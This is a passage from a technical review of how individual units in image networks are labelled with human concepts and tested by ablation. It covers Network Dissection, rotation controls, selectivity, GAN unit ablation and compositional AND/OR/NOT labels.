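Suppose a layer represents bicycles along a direction of length 1 that gives equal weight to four units. The squares of the weights add up to 1, so each weight is 0.5. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how close they are, from 0 for a right angle to 1 for the same direction. Each of the four units has a cosine of 0.5 with the bicycle direction, while a random direction in a space of 256 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 1/16, or 0.06, positive or negative. Rotating the units into random mixtures would therefore destroy their partial match with bicycles, and a learned combination of the four units would improve on it, up to a cosine of 1.

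Consistent with this, Fong and Vedaldi found that for about 82% of the concepts at conv5, units with higher IoU for the concept also tended to have larger positive weights in the combination. The learned combinations therefore rely heavily on units that score well on their own.

A rotation can also improve on the units if it isn't random. Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023), in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, searched for one without using labels. They reasoned that a patch of a picture shows only a few concepts, so each patch should have high values on a few axes and low values on the rest. They looked for the rotation that came closest to this, then used Broden to name the new axes. In the last layers of several well-known networks, the new axes matched concepts better than the units did.

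Together, these experiments rank learned directions first, units second and random axes last. The size of the gap between learned directions and units is uncertain, because Doumanoglou and colleagues learned the activation thresholds for their new axes but kept the 0.5% threshold for the units, so their axes may also have benefited from escaping the ceiling. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* cites 2026 work by Khosla and colleagues in which the native axes of convolutional networks are close to the optimal alignment, and much closer than those of language models. This is compatible with a modest advantage for learned axes.

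### Architectures and training data

Bau and colleagues, and later Zhou and colleagues, compared networks by counting detectors in the last convolutional layer, where they found the most. ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. VGG had the highest ratio of unique detectors to units.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that deeper networks have more interpretable units. The ranking by number of Broden concepts covered is consistent with that, but it doesn't show whether depth is the reason, because the networks also differ in many other ways, including the number of units in the layer. ResNet's last convolutional layer has 2,048 units and AlexNet's has 256, so ResNet has eight times as many chances to match a concept.

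Networks trained on Places had more unique detectors than networks trained on ImageNet. The networks in each comparison had the same architecture, so the training data must account for most of the difference. The hand-labelling study's explanation, that objects are the natural parts of scenes, applies here too.

However, Broden may make the difference look larger than it is. ImageNet has more than a hundred categories for breeds of dog, and a network that must tell them apart could well have ten units for ten kinds of dog. If "dog" is the closest label available, those ten units count as only one unique detector, whereas a Places network's units for beds, lamps and stoves would each have their own label.

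### Networks trained without labels

In self-supervised learning, a network trains on a task whose answers come from the pictures or videos themselves. Zhou and colleagues examined twelve such networks, all but one based on AlexNet. Their tasks included putting video frames in order, reassembling the pieces of a picture, restoring colour to a grey picture and predicting the sounds that go with a video frame. None had as many unique detectors as an AlexNet trained on Places365. The self-supervised networks had many detectors for textures and relatively few for objects.

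The task affected which concepts appeared. The network that predicted sounds had some detectors for objects and parts, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that recognising people and cars would help it do this. The network that restored colour unsurprisingly had almost no colour detectors, because it received only grey pictures. The team also trained a ResNet18 from scratch to caption photographs, and many object detectors emerged. Captions mention objects, so a network can evidently learn object detectors from sentences as well as from category labels.

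The low counts for self-supervised networks may understate what these networks learned. Broden has 584 concepts for objects but only 47 for textures, so a layer in which every unit detected a texture could have at most 47 unique detectors. Fong and Vedaldi also found that combining units improved the scores of self-supervised networks by a factor of five to six, more than for networks trained with labels. They concluded that self-supervised networks spread Broden's concepts over more units. If so, a count of single-unit matches would miss much of what such networks have learned.

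Zhou and colleagues also tested whether networks with more object detectors are more useful for other tasks. They trained a simple linear classifier on each network's last-layer activations to recognise scenes, objects or human actions in other datasets. Networks with more unique object detectors generally did better. But the supervised and self-supervised networks formed two separate clusters, so much of the correlation may only reflect the difference in training. The best network for recognising actions was a ResNet trained on ImageNet, which had fewer unique object detectors than the same architecture trained on Places365.

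### Width, dropout and batch normalisation

To study the effect of width, the number of units in a layer, Bau and colleagues tripled AlexNet's conv5 from 256 to 768 units. They also removed the fully connected layers and connected the average of each unit's map directly to the output. The new network was half a percentage point less accurate than the standard AlexNet but had many more detectors and unique detectors. Zhou and colleagues then also widened the other convolutional layers, except conv1, and found more unique detectors in those layers.

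Width may not explain the whole increase, because the top of the network also changed. A network whose output depends directly on the average of each map might favour nameable units for other reasons. The next step is easier to interpret because it changed only the width. Going from 768 units to 1,024 and then 2,048 didn't significantly increase the number of unique detectors. If that number stays the same between 768 and 2,048 units, the ratio of unique detectors to units falls by more than 60%. Bau and colleagues suggested that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that more concepts may not help it to classify scenes.

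For the remaining comparisons, the team trained variants of AlexNet on Places205. Three variants differed only in their random starting weights and ended up with similar numbers of detectors and unique detectors. This suggests that chance differences between training runs are small, which matters when comparing the other variants.

One variant was trained without dropout in the fully connected layers. Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step so that the network doesn't come to depend on any of them. Without it, conv5 had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Accuracy was 49.2%, compared with about 50.0% for the three repeats.

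Another variant added batch normalisation to every convolutional layer. This step rescales each unit's activations to a standard average and spread for each batch of images, which usually speeds up training. The network was slightly more accurate, at 50.5%, but had significantly fewer detectors.

Bau and colleagues measured that drop, but their explanation for it is a conjecture, which they call their "intuition". They suggest that batch normalisation evens out the scale of the activations, which makes it easy for the network to rotate its axes during training. The effect would then resemble that of the random rotation, which removed most of the unique detectors without affecting accuracy.

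The conjecture is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. Batch normalisation rescales each unit separately and doesn't itself mix units, and the activation function still acts on one unit at a time, which should favour the units' own axes. ResNet and DenseNet both use batch normalisation and have the highest counts, so it doesn't prevent a large network from having many detectors. A search for a better rotation, like the one by Doumanoglou and colleagues, could help to settle the question, because if batch normalisation has merely rotated the axes, rotating them back should recover the missing detectors.

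### Weaknesses of the count

All these comparisons depend on the cut-off of 0.04. Bau and colleagues reported a stable ranking for their own networks, but this may not hold for others. For example, if one layer matches 60 concepts with an IoU of 0.05 each and another matches 40 with an IoU of 0.15 each, the first ranks higher at a cut-off of 0.04, but the second ranks higher at 0.06 because the first no longer has any detectors.

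Doumanoglou and colleagues avoid choosing a cut-off by adding up the counts for every possible cut-off between 0 and 1. A unit with an IoU of 0.15 counts as a detector at all cut-offs up to 0.15, so it adds 0.15 to the total. Their number of detectors is therefore the sum of all the units' scores, and their number of unique detectors is the sum of the best score for each concept. In the example, the layer with 60 weak matches gets 3.0 and the layer with 40 stronger ones gets 6.0. These totals rise with accuracy as well as coverage, and they would make a better standard than the original count, although the ceiling on large concepts still affects every score.

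The count also tends to increase with the number of units, so it might favour large networks, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. Dividing by the number of units overcorrects, because each extra unit that matches no new concept lowers the ratio. It would be fairer to draw 256 units at random from each layer, count the concepts they match and average the counts over many draws.

Some units would match concepts even without any special alignment. The rotation test gives an idea of how many, because a randomly rotated conv5 still has a fifth as many unique detectors as the original. A detector count is therefore easier to interpret next to the count for the same layer after rotation. If rotation barely lowers the count, there is little evidence that the network's units align with concepts better than random directions do.

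Freiesleben objects that only about a quarter of Broden's 1,197 concepts, or about 300, match any unit in ResNet. AlexNet's conv5 could not reach even that share, because its 256 units, with one label each, can cover at most 21% of the concepts. ResNet has enough units to cover them all, so a shortage of units does not explain its result. But some matches are hidden because each unit keeps only its best label. If the only unit that passes the cut-off for "cat" scores higher for "leg", then "cat" counts as unmatched.

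A concept without a matching unit may still be present in the layer. Fong and Vedaldi could often recover concepts from combinations of units when single units matched them poorly. This supports Freiesleben's main claim that networks may learn human concepts but don't store them in individual units. The number of unique detectors therefore shouldn't be used to estimate how many concepts a network has learned.

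More recent work scores learned directions instead of units. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence in Deep Vision Networks*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) no longer require the directions to be at right angles, a constraint that poorly fits concepts that occur together, such as cars and wheels. Their method learns two directions for each concept. One shows where in a picture the concept appears, and moving the activations along the other shows how the network's answer depends on the concept. They named the directions with Network Dissection, and these often scored substantially better than directions from older methods that also work without labels, such as principal component analysis. A count of these directions wouldn't be comparable with the 2017 counts, because the method learns both the directions and their thresholds, whereas the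 earlier researchers took the units as training had left them.

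## What happens when labelled units are switched off

A label such as "lamp" describes what a unit responds to, but not whether the rest of the network uses that response. A unit could track lamps closely while the layers above give it almost no weight, and the network would then classify pictures just as well without it. Freiesleben therefore sets two conditions for claiming that a unit represents a concept. The first, which is the only one IoU measures, is that the unit is active when the concept is present. The second is that removing or altering the unit changes the part the concept plays in the network's predictions.

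Ablation is the usual test of whether a network relies on a unit. Researchers set the unit's output to zero for every picture, leave the rest of the network unchanged, and measure how much worse the network performs. They can do this at any checkpoint, or return the unit to an earlier state instead of setting it to zero, but the main studies used fully trained networks. They can also measure the damage over all pictures or one category at a time. In 2018, that choice led two teams to opposite views of whether single units matter.

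### The dispute over class-selective units

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than other units. For each unit they took the average activation on the class that activates it most, μmax, and the average on all the other classes, μrest:

selectivity = (μmax − μrest) ÷ (μmax + μrest)

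A unit that averages 6 on terriers and 2 on everything else scores (6 − 2) ÷ (6 + 2), or 0.5. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1.

The team ablated units one at a time in three networks: a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories), and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. They measured how much each ablation changed the network's loss (the error that training reduces) on the test pictures.

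A unit's selectivity poorly predicted the damage from removing it. The rank correlation between the two was only 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, where removing more selective units tended to do less harm. Early layers produced most of that negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that studying them one by one might be misleading. They cautioned that they had measured only class selectivity, and that the result might not extend to units selective for features. This is a major caveat for concept labels, since most name things that many classes share, such as wheels or stripes.

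In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) ran similar ablations on AlexNet and ResNet18, trained on ImageNet and on Places365, and also recorded the loss of accuracy for each class. One conv5 unit in the Places AlexNet responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points.

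Every class has the same number of test pictures, so the overall loss is the average of the 365 class losses. A loss of 50 points on one class therefore adds only 50/365, or about 0.14 points, to the overall loss.

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on each of two classes | 30 points | 0.5 points |
| Loss on each of the other 363 | 0 | 0.5 points |
| Overall loss | 0.16 points | 0.5 points |
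| Largest loss on any class | 30 points | 0.5 points |

Switching off unit B causes three times as much overall loss as switching off unit A, but unit A's largest class loss is sixty times unit B's. A class-selective unit will probably resemble unit A. Zhou and colleagues found both patterns in the same AlexNet: the more selective units tended to cause smaller overall losses but larger losses on the class they affected most. The two teams' measurements are therefore compatible, but the second study undermines the inference that selective units don't matter.

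Averaging explains less of the CIFAR-10 result. With ten classes, a loss of 30 points on two of them would lower overall accuracy by 6 points, which is hard to miss. Redundancy may matter more there, since each of the last three layers has 512 units, or about fifty per class. This is only a guess, and simple duplication may not explain such results in general. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, found that class-selective units were highly independent of the other units in their layer and still not critical to generalisation.

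The largest class loss tends to come out too high because it is the worst of 365 noisy measurements. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer at random, as in the rotation test, set one of the rotated coordinates to zero, and rotated back. Noise inflates the largest class losses for these random directions too, but they were still smaller than those for the real units. For more than half of the conv5 units, the largest class loss was over 10 points.

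A unit's IoU, which measures how well it matches a concept, also predicted its largest class loss, though less strongly than class selectivity did. The team's explanation is that a unit for a concept contributes to many classes. To test whether concept scores could predict which class would suffer most, they trained a simple classifier on the conv5 units of three AlexNets and tested it on two others that had started from different random weights. It identified the worst-hit class for 38.7% of the units, compared with 0.3% for random guessing among 365 classes. Measures based directly on classes did no better. The concept scores clearly contain information about what the network uses a unit for, but the classifier used a unit's scores for all 1,198 concepts in that version of Broden, so the test doesn't show how much the top label alone would reveal.

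Training methods can change how much a network's accuracy depends on any one unit. When Zhou and colleagues applied 50% dropout to conv5 itself, the largest losses in class accuracy shrank greatly, and Network Dissection identified far fewer interpretable units. Batch normalisation also reduced the losses. Morcos and colleagues had found that it made units less class-selective while increasing the information each unit carried about the classes. That fits the earlier conjecture that batch normalisation mixes concepts across units, although it isn't evidence that the mixing is a rotation in particular.

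### Twenty units for a ski resort

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* extended the ablations from single units to groups, using a VGG-16 trained on Places365. It also replaced Broden's outlines with ones drawn by a segmentation network, and split each object into top, bottom, left and right halves. This gave 1,825 concepts, many of them parts.

Automatic segmentation made it possible to label units using the kind of images the network was trained on, and even computer-generated images. However, the segmentations contain errors. The segmentation network's mean IoU was 23.4% for objects and 28.8% for parts, so a good chair unit scores lower whenever the segmentation network misses a chair. The team also counted each unit as active on 1% of locations instead of 0.5%. This doubles the maximum possible score for large concepts, so a concept covering up to a quarter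 of the pixels can still reach 0.04.

One unit matched airplanes with an IoU of only 0.09. The team checked it on ImageNet, whose labels don't depend on the segmentation network. A threshold on the unit's highest activation separated the two airplane classes from the other 998 with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, so a unit with a low IoU can evidently still be a fairly good detector.

The team removed each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer in turn and ranked them by how much this lowered the network's accuracy on one class in the training pictures. They then removed groups of units, without retraining, and tested the network on pictures it hadn't been trained on. They again measured balanced accuracy, which for ski resorts is the average of the share of ski resort pictures that the network recognises and the share of other pictures that it correctly doesn't call ski resorts.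 Chance is 50%.

| Units removed | Ski resort, balanced accuracy | All 365 classes, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

A network that never labels a picture "ski resort" has a balanced accuracy of 50% for that class, because it is wrong about every ski resort and right about all the other pictures. At 53.5%, the network had almost lost the ability to recognise ski resorts, while its overall accuracy had hardly changed. The results for the other classes were similar. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced its balanced accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the 492 least important lowered it by only 3.6 points.

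A balanced accuracy of 77.7% is compatible with many false alarms. A network that recognised 90% of ski resorts but also mislabelled a third of all other pictures as ski resorts would score 78%. The 20 units are enough to separate ski resorts from most other scenes, but a network with only those units is nearly useless as a scene classifier.

The four most important units for ski resorts had the labels snow, mountain, house and tree. The team ranked units only by how much damage switching them off caused, so the fact that these labels suit ski resorts is evidence that they describe something the network uses. However, this is one example, chosen for display. More generally, units among the four most important for many classes matched concepts better than units that were important for one class or none. This agrees with the 2018 finding that concept units contribute to many classes. A snow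 unit, for instance, could help the network recognise ski slopes and glaciers as well as ski resorts.

The team also altered pictures by amounts too small to see, so that the network misclassified them. When the network mistook an altered ski resort picture for a bedroom, its units for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, and its units for beds, heads and sofas became more active. Across 1,000 such pictures, the units that changed most were those that ablation had ranked as important to the correct class or the wrong one.

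### Removing trees from generated pictures

An image generator's output contains trees, so ablating a tree unit can show the unit's effect on the trees themselves, rather than only on the scene names that a classifier outputs. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) studied generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to turn random numbers into pictures that a second network can't tell from real ones. A tree unit in the generator is active before the picture exists, so the team labelled it by comparing its activation map with the trees that the segmentation network found in the finished picture.

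The 2020 paper reports the clearest test, on a generator of church exteriors. In one layer of 512 units, the team switched off the 20 with the highest IoU for trees, then generated 10,000 pictures. The area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. The buildings stayed, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. Because the units were chosen by their labels, this experiment tests the labels more directly than the ski resort one. The labels identified units that produce trees fairly well, but almost half the tree area remained, so other units must produce trees too.

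The team also forced 20 door units to high values at chosen places. Doors appeared on buildings, especially where there was already a window, in a size and style that suited the building. Adding one to a tree or the sky was nearly impossible. The effect of these units therefore depends on what the rest of the network computes about the surroundings.

A unit can match trees closely without helping to produce them, so Bau and colleagues also searched for units by their average causal effect. This is the amount of a concept in the pictures when the units are forced on, minus the amount when they are forced off. In a generator of conference rooms, removing 20 units chosen this way erased most of the people, curtains and windows, but tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. They suggested that the generator has not learned to leave chairs out because chairs define a conference room.

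A simpler explanation is that more than 20 units produce chairs. In one layer of a living-room generator, 65 units matched sofas, so removing 20 would leave 45. Removing all the matching units could help decide between the two explanations.

In the same paper, people picked out 20 units that were active where generated pictures had visible faults. With those units switched off, raters preferred the new pictures to the originals 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% when 20 random units were switched off as a control. The improvement therefore came from those particular units rather than from switching off units in general.

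### Networks trained to be less selective

Ablation shows what a network loses when it was trained with a unit and then has to work without it. It can't show whether the network had to learn such a unit in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, addressed this by changing the training objective:

loss = classification error − α × average class selectivity

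Training minimises the loss, so a negative α discourages selective units and a positive α encourages them. Each version was trained twenty times from different random starts.

A ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, had an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.57% when training neither penalized nor encouraged selectivity (α = 0). Penalizing selectivity at α = −1 lowered it to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.60%. At α = −3, selectivity was only 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as at α = 0. Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy even at the smallest positive α tested, and accuracy fell to about 25% at α = 5. On CIFAR-10, another ResNet could lose nearly all its selectivity with a drop of about 2 percentage points in accuracy.

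Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective mixtures of units to check whether the networks had only moved selectivity from single units into mixtures, as a rotation of the axes would. In most layers, these mixtures also became less selective as the penalty grew, so the networks had not merely done this. In the last two convolutional layers, the upper limit on the selectivity of mixtures hardly changed, so the networks may have kept some class information in mixtures there. This matters because the late layers are where ablation studies found units that single classes depend on.

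These findings are consistent with the bed and waterfall results, because a trained network can depend on its selective units even if different training would have produced an equally accurate network with fewer of them. Also, the penalty was on class selectivity, and a wheel unit that responds to many kinds of vehicle has lower class selectivity than a unit for one kind. These experiments don't show whether a network could do equally well without any units for wheels or snow.

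### Tests on newer networks

Some recent tests edit the image instead of switching off units. *LINE* (2026) used an image generator to remove the labelled concept from photographs. Erasing a volcano or a steam train reduced the activation of the corresponding ResNet50 unit to nearly zero. This supports the labels by showing that the concepts drive the units, but it doesn't test how the units affect the network's output.

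*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) tested how removing patterns of activation found by a sparse autoencoder affected the answers of a vision transformer, ViT-B. For each class, the researchers removed the pattern most correlated with it and compared the damage to that class with the damage to a randomly chosen one. In the deeper half of the network, the randomly chosen class was harmed more. Patterns based on how much units contribute to the output were better targeted. In this transformer, the activations that best indicated a class were often not the ones that produced the answer. The comparison used only ten pictures per class, but it is a serious reason not to assume that the results from AlexNet and VGG-16 apply to other networks.

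The choice of measure also matters. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) ablated groups of connected units in several kinds of vision network. It measured the drop in the class score for convolutional networks, but used accuracy for transformers because a rescaling step can hide score changes that still alter the decision.

### Why the damage can mislead

If two units both detect lamps, removing either one may do no harm, so a researcher who removes units one at a time could conclude that the network doesn't rely on detecting lamps. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) measured such redundancy in models that combine vision and language, for attention heads, which are larger components than units. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing 21 heads together changed some of the answers, and for 85.5% of those, removing a single head was never enough. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted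 for 60.3% of the group's effect, so redundancy has to be measured for each model.

Later parts of a network can also compensate for a missing part, an effect called self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) proposes that this happens in language models because some later neurons already oppose an earlier neuron's effect in the intact network. Deleting the earlier neuron would then stop that opposition, which looks like a repair. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) measured compensation in a vision network after removing whole blocks of layers. A small loss after ablation can therefore mean either that the network made little use of the part or that other parts compensated for its removal.

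Ablation can also exaggerate a unit's importance. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) distinguishes two sources of damage: the network loses the unit's information, and the fixed value that replaces the unit's activation may push later layers outside their normal range. Setting a unit to zero usually causes little disruption if its activation function often outputs zero. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average activation did significantly more damage in their CIFAR-10 networks than setting them to zero.

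Good controls separate these effects. The MambaVision study compared each ablation with disturbances of the same size that were unrelated to what the block had computed. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used two controls when testing single autoencoder features in an aircraft classifier. One switched off a random feature instead. The other passed the activations through the autoencoder with every feature on, because an imperfect reconstruction can change the classifier's output by itself.

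## Labels made of several concepts joined by AND, OR and NOT

In one ResNet18 trained on Places365, Network Dissection labels a unit "bullring", with an IoU of only 0.05. The unit also responds to tennis courts, baseball fields and several other sports grounds. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) lets a label combine several concepts using AND, OR and NOT. Its ten-concept label for this unit includes eight kinds of sports ground and excludes football fields and railings, which raises the IoU to 0.17.

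### How a formula raises the score

"A OR B" covers every pixel with at least one of the two labels, "A AND B" covers the pixels with both, and "A AND NOT B" covers those with the first label but not the second. Another unit in the same network has the label "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The table illustrates this formula with invented counts for a unit active on 10 pixels.

| Label | Pixels covered | Covered and active | Covered or active | IoU |
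|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 20 | 6 | 24 | 0.25 |
| water OR river | 26 | 9 | 27 | 0.33 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 14 | 8 | 16 | 0.50 |

The river adds 6 pixels, and the unit is active on 3 of them. Of the 26 pixels of water or river, 12 are blue, but the unit is active on only one of those. Excluding blue therefore removes one matching pixel and 11 that didn't match.

The same arithmetic gives a rule for when an extra concept helps. Let I be the intersection and U the union, so that the IoU is I/U. Using OR to add a concept brings in i new active pixels, which increase the intersection, and e new inactive ones, which increase the union. The score becomes

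(I + i) ÷ (U + e)

and this is higher than before whenever i/e is greater than I/U. If AND NOT removes r active and s inactive pixels, the score becomes (I − r) ÷ (U − s), which is an improvement whenever r/s is less than I/U.

The average IoU for single-concept labels in this layer is 0.059. At that level, it is fairly easy to raise the score by adding or excluding a concept. Adding one raises the score if the unit is active on more than 5.6% of the new pixels, and excluding one raises it if the unit is active on less than 5.6% of the pixels removed.

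### Searching for a formula

Mu and Andreas studied the 512 units of the network's last convolutional layer. They built labels from 1,105 primitive concepts, which are the scenes, objects, parts and colours labelled in ADE20k, one of the datasets in Broden. They kept Network Dissection's 0.5% activation threshold.

There are about 12 billion ways to join three of these concepts one after another, which is too many to score for every unit. The team therefore used a beam search, which extends only the most promising formulas:

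1. The program scores all 1,105 concepts and keeps the ten with the highest IoU. These ten are the beam.
2. It joins each formula in the beam to every concept, using OR, AND and AND NOT in turn. This makes about 33,000 new formulas.
3. It scores the new formulas and keeps the best ten as the next beam.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the formulas reach a maximum length, then returns the one with the highest IoU.

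For the water unit, the first beam might contain "water", the second "water OR river" and the third the whole formula. The program can miss the best formula because it keeps only ten at each step and may drop one that needed just one more concept to become the best.

### Coherent and polysemantic units

With up to ten concepts per label, the average IoU rose from 0.059 to 0.099, an increase of 68%. Longer formulas brought little further improvement. Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) repeated the search on the same layer in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* and got averages of 0.058, 0.076 and 0.085 for one, two and three concepts. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from adding the second and third concepts.

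Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 units and their ten-concept formulas. They judged that 88 of the units (69%) had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, and that the other 31% were polysemantic. They sorted the 88 meaningful units into three groups:

| Group | Units | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The words in the formula are related | 50 | different kinds of tower |
| The images look alike but the words are unrelated | 28 | cradle OR autobus OR fire escape |
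| A narrower version of a known concept | 10 | (water OR river) AND NOT blue |

The cradle, bus and fire escape all have vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. A formula can therefore partly make up for a concept missing from the dataset by listing things that share it. But for these 28 units, someone still has to look at the pictures to work out what the listed things have in common.

Combining concepts can raise IoU as much for polysemantic units as for coherent ones, so a large rise does not show that a unit has one meaning. For one polysemantic unit, the best single label was an indoor ice rink, with an IoU of 0.031. A ten-concept formula that included basketball courts, boxing rings, windmills and fire escapes raised the IoU to 0.112. The formula is useful here because it reveals the mixture of concepts that the single label hid.

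Formulas also made the labels more distinct. Only 42% of the single-concept labels belonged to just one unit, compared with 97% of the three-concept labels. For example, 15 units shared the single label "pool table" and 12 shared "house". Mu and Andreas take this as evidence that the units are specialised, but it is weak evidence because, with billions of possible formulas, two units would seldom get exactly the same one even if they responded to nearly the same things.

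### Accuracy and altered pictures

The team tested whether units with a good label help the network by measuring its accuracy on the pictures where each unit was active. Accuracy tended to be higher for units with a higher IoU. The correlation was 0.31, so IoU accounted for about a tenth of the variation in accuracy between units. The correlation became stronger as the formulas got longer, which suggests that the extra concepts carry some information about the units. The correlation doesn't show that well-labelled units cause correct answers, because pictures full of easily labelled things may also be easier to classify.

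In a network that compares the meanings of two sentences, the same measurement gave a correlation of −0.60. The units whose labels fit best responded to crude cues, such as the word "nobody", that often lead to wrong answers. A unit with a high IoU can therefore make a network worse.

The most direct evidence that the formulas are informative comes from pictures that Mu and Andreas edited by hand. Each unit they studied connects directly to the output, with one weight for each scene category. For a given category, they picked a unit with an odd-looking formula from among those with the largest weights, then edited a picture based on that formula.

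A unit that responds to water that isn't blue contributes strongly to "swimming hole". Colouring the water blue in an image of a swimming hole changed the network's answer to "grotto". A unit that contributes to "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos, and pasting an igloo into an image of a corridor changed the answer from "corridor" to "clean room". In similar tests, adding a cradle to a street scene produced "fire escape", and adding laundry machines to a forest path produced "viaduct".

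The blue water also fooled several other networks trained on Places365, so the cause is probably a bias in the training pictures that many networks pick up. The igloo fooled only the network whose units had been labelled. It worked at most sizes and positions, while the cradle was less reliable.

The formulas helped to predict the network's behaviour, since the label "clean room" alone would give no reason to paste an igloo into a corridor. But the paper presents only a few chosen examples and gives no success rate for edits based on formulas in general.

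### Does a longer formula explain more?

Some rise in IoU was expected, as with Fong and Vedaldi's weighted combinations of units, because a search that allows longer formulas still includes every single concept. The search also chooses and scores the formulas on the same pictures, so some of the gain could be coincidence. Choosing each formula on half of the pictures and scoring it on the other half would show how much of the gain is coincidence.

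Some long labels are suspect because they include concepts that add little or nothing to the score. One unit's three-concept label, "reception OR work surface OR bar", has an IoU of 0.106. Adding seven more concepts, including "NOT desk", "NOT bottle" and "NOT drawer", raises this only to 0.107. Another ten-concept label, joined by OR, includes both "aqueduct" and "viaduct" twice, and the repeats can't change the score.

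A longer label can fit a unit better but explain it less well. The clearest case is a unit that responds to red things. Its best single-concept label is "red", with an IoU of 0.045. When the program can use three concepts, it chooses "fire station OR bullring OR boxing ring" instead. This scores 0.058, but a reader has to guess that the three places have red in common.

In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) compared single labels with three-concept formulas on the last layer of a ResNet18 to check whether other measures improve along with IoU.

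| Measure | One concept | Three concepts |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Share of the active region that the label covers | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Share of the labelled region where the unit is active | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Share of pictures with the label where the unit is active on it | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Similarity of the activations when only the labelled region is visible | 0.62 | 0.57 |

Two of the four other measures rose slightly and two fell. La Rosa and colleagues concluded that the formulas were only slightly better than single labels, and attributed the higher IoU to the formulas' greater length.

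Still, the added concepts aren't arbitrary. A unit is active on 0.5% of all pixels, but for an added concept to raise an average score, the unit must be active on at least 5.6% of that concept's pixels, about eleven times the overall rate. Most of the gain comes from formulas of two or three concepts, and these seem worth having, especially when they reveal a mixture like gyms and windmills. There is little reason to add a seventh or eighth concept unless it leads to a prediction that someone then tests.

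### Labelling the weaker activations

These formulas describe only the top 0.5% of a unit's activity. La Rosa and colleagues also labelled the rest. They used K-means, a standard clustering method, to divide each unit's activations above zero into five ranges of similar values, then searched for a three-concept formula for each range. In each search, a location counts as active if its activation falls within that range.

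Each search took more than an hour, so running five per unit would have been slow. To speed them up, the team first estimated the highest IoU each formula could reach, using the size of each labelled region and rectangles drawn inside and around it. They then calculated the exact IoU only for formulas whose estimate was high enough to rank among the best. This reduced the number of exact calculations from about 40,000 per unit to 129 on average, and the time to under two minutes, without changing which formula the beam search finds.

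The table gives the average IoU for each range in the ResNet18 and the share of units whose labels the team calls "unspecialized".

| Range of activations | IoU | Unspecialized |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% |

The lowest range has the best IoU and the least informative labels. These are typically formulas such as "black OR blue OR grey" or "black OR blue OR sky", and the same few recur across many units. When the researchers ran the method on untrained networks, where activations are random, every range got labels of this kind.

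This control is strong evidence that a high IoU can be meaningless, because two large regions overlap considerably by chance. If a range of activations and a formula each cover a random half of the pixels, their IoU is about one third, which is higher than nearly every score in Network Dissection. IoUs are therefore comparable only between regions of similar size. But the control also supports the formulas for strong activations, because in the trained network the upper three ranges almost never got these default labels.

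The labels for a unit's middle activation ranges are often related to the label for its highest range. For example, one unit has moderate activations for streets in general and high activations for streets in more specific settings. Weaker activations also tend to surround the object that causes the strongest ones. But another unit has unrelated labels in different ranges, namely windmills, closets and amusement parks.

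The team inspected 128 units and judged about 85% to be polysemantic over the whole range of activations, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found for the top 0.5%. The team's standard was much stricter, since a unit counted as having one meaning only if the labels for all five ranges were related, and the team warns that these judgements are subjective. The figures still suggest, as Gale and colleagues' results did for AlexNet, that a label based on the strongest responses often doesn't hold for the weaker ones.

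### Image labels and the AUC score

Outlining concepts in thousands of pictures is expensive. The method of Bykov and colleagues, called INVERT, needs only to know whether each picture contains the concept. It reduces a unit's activation map to one number per picture, usually the average, and then asks how well this number separates pictures with the concept from pictures without it. The measure is the AUC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". To calculate it, pair every picture that has the concept with every picture that doesn't:

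AUC = pairs in which the picture with the concept has the higher activation ÷ all pairs

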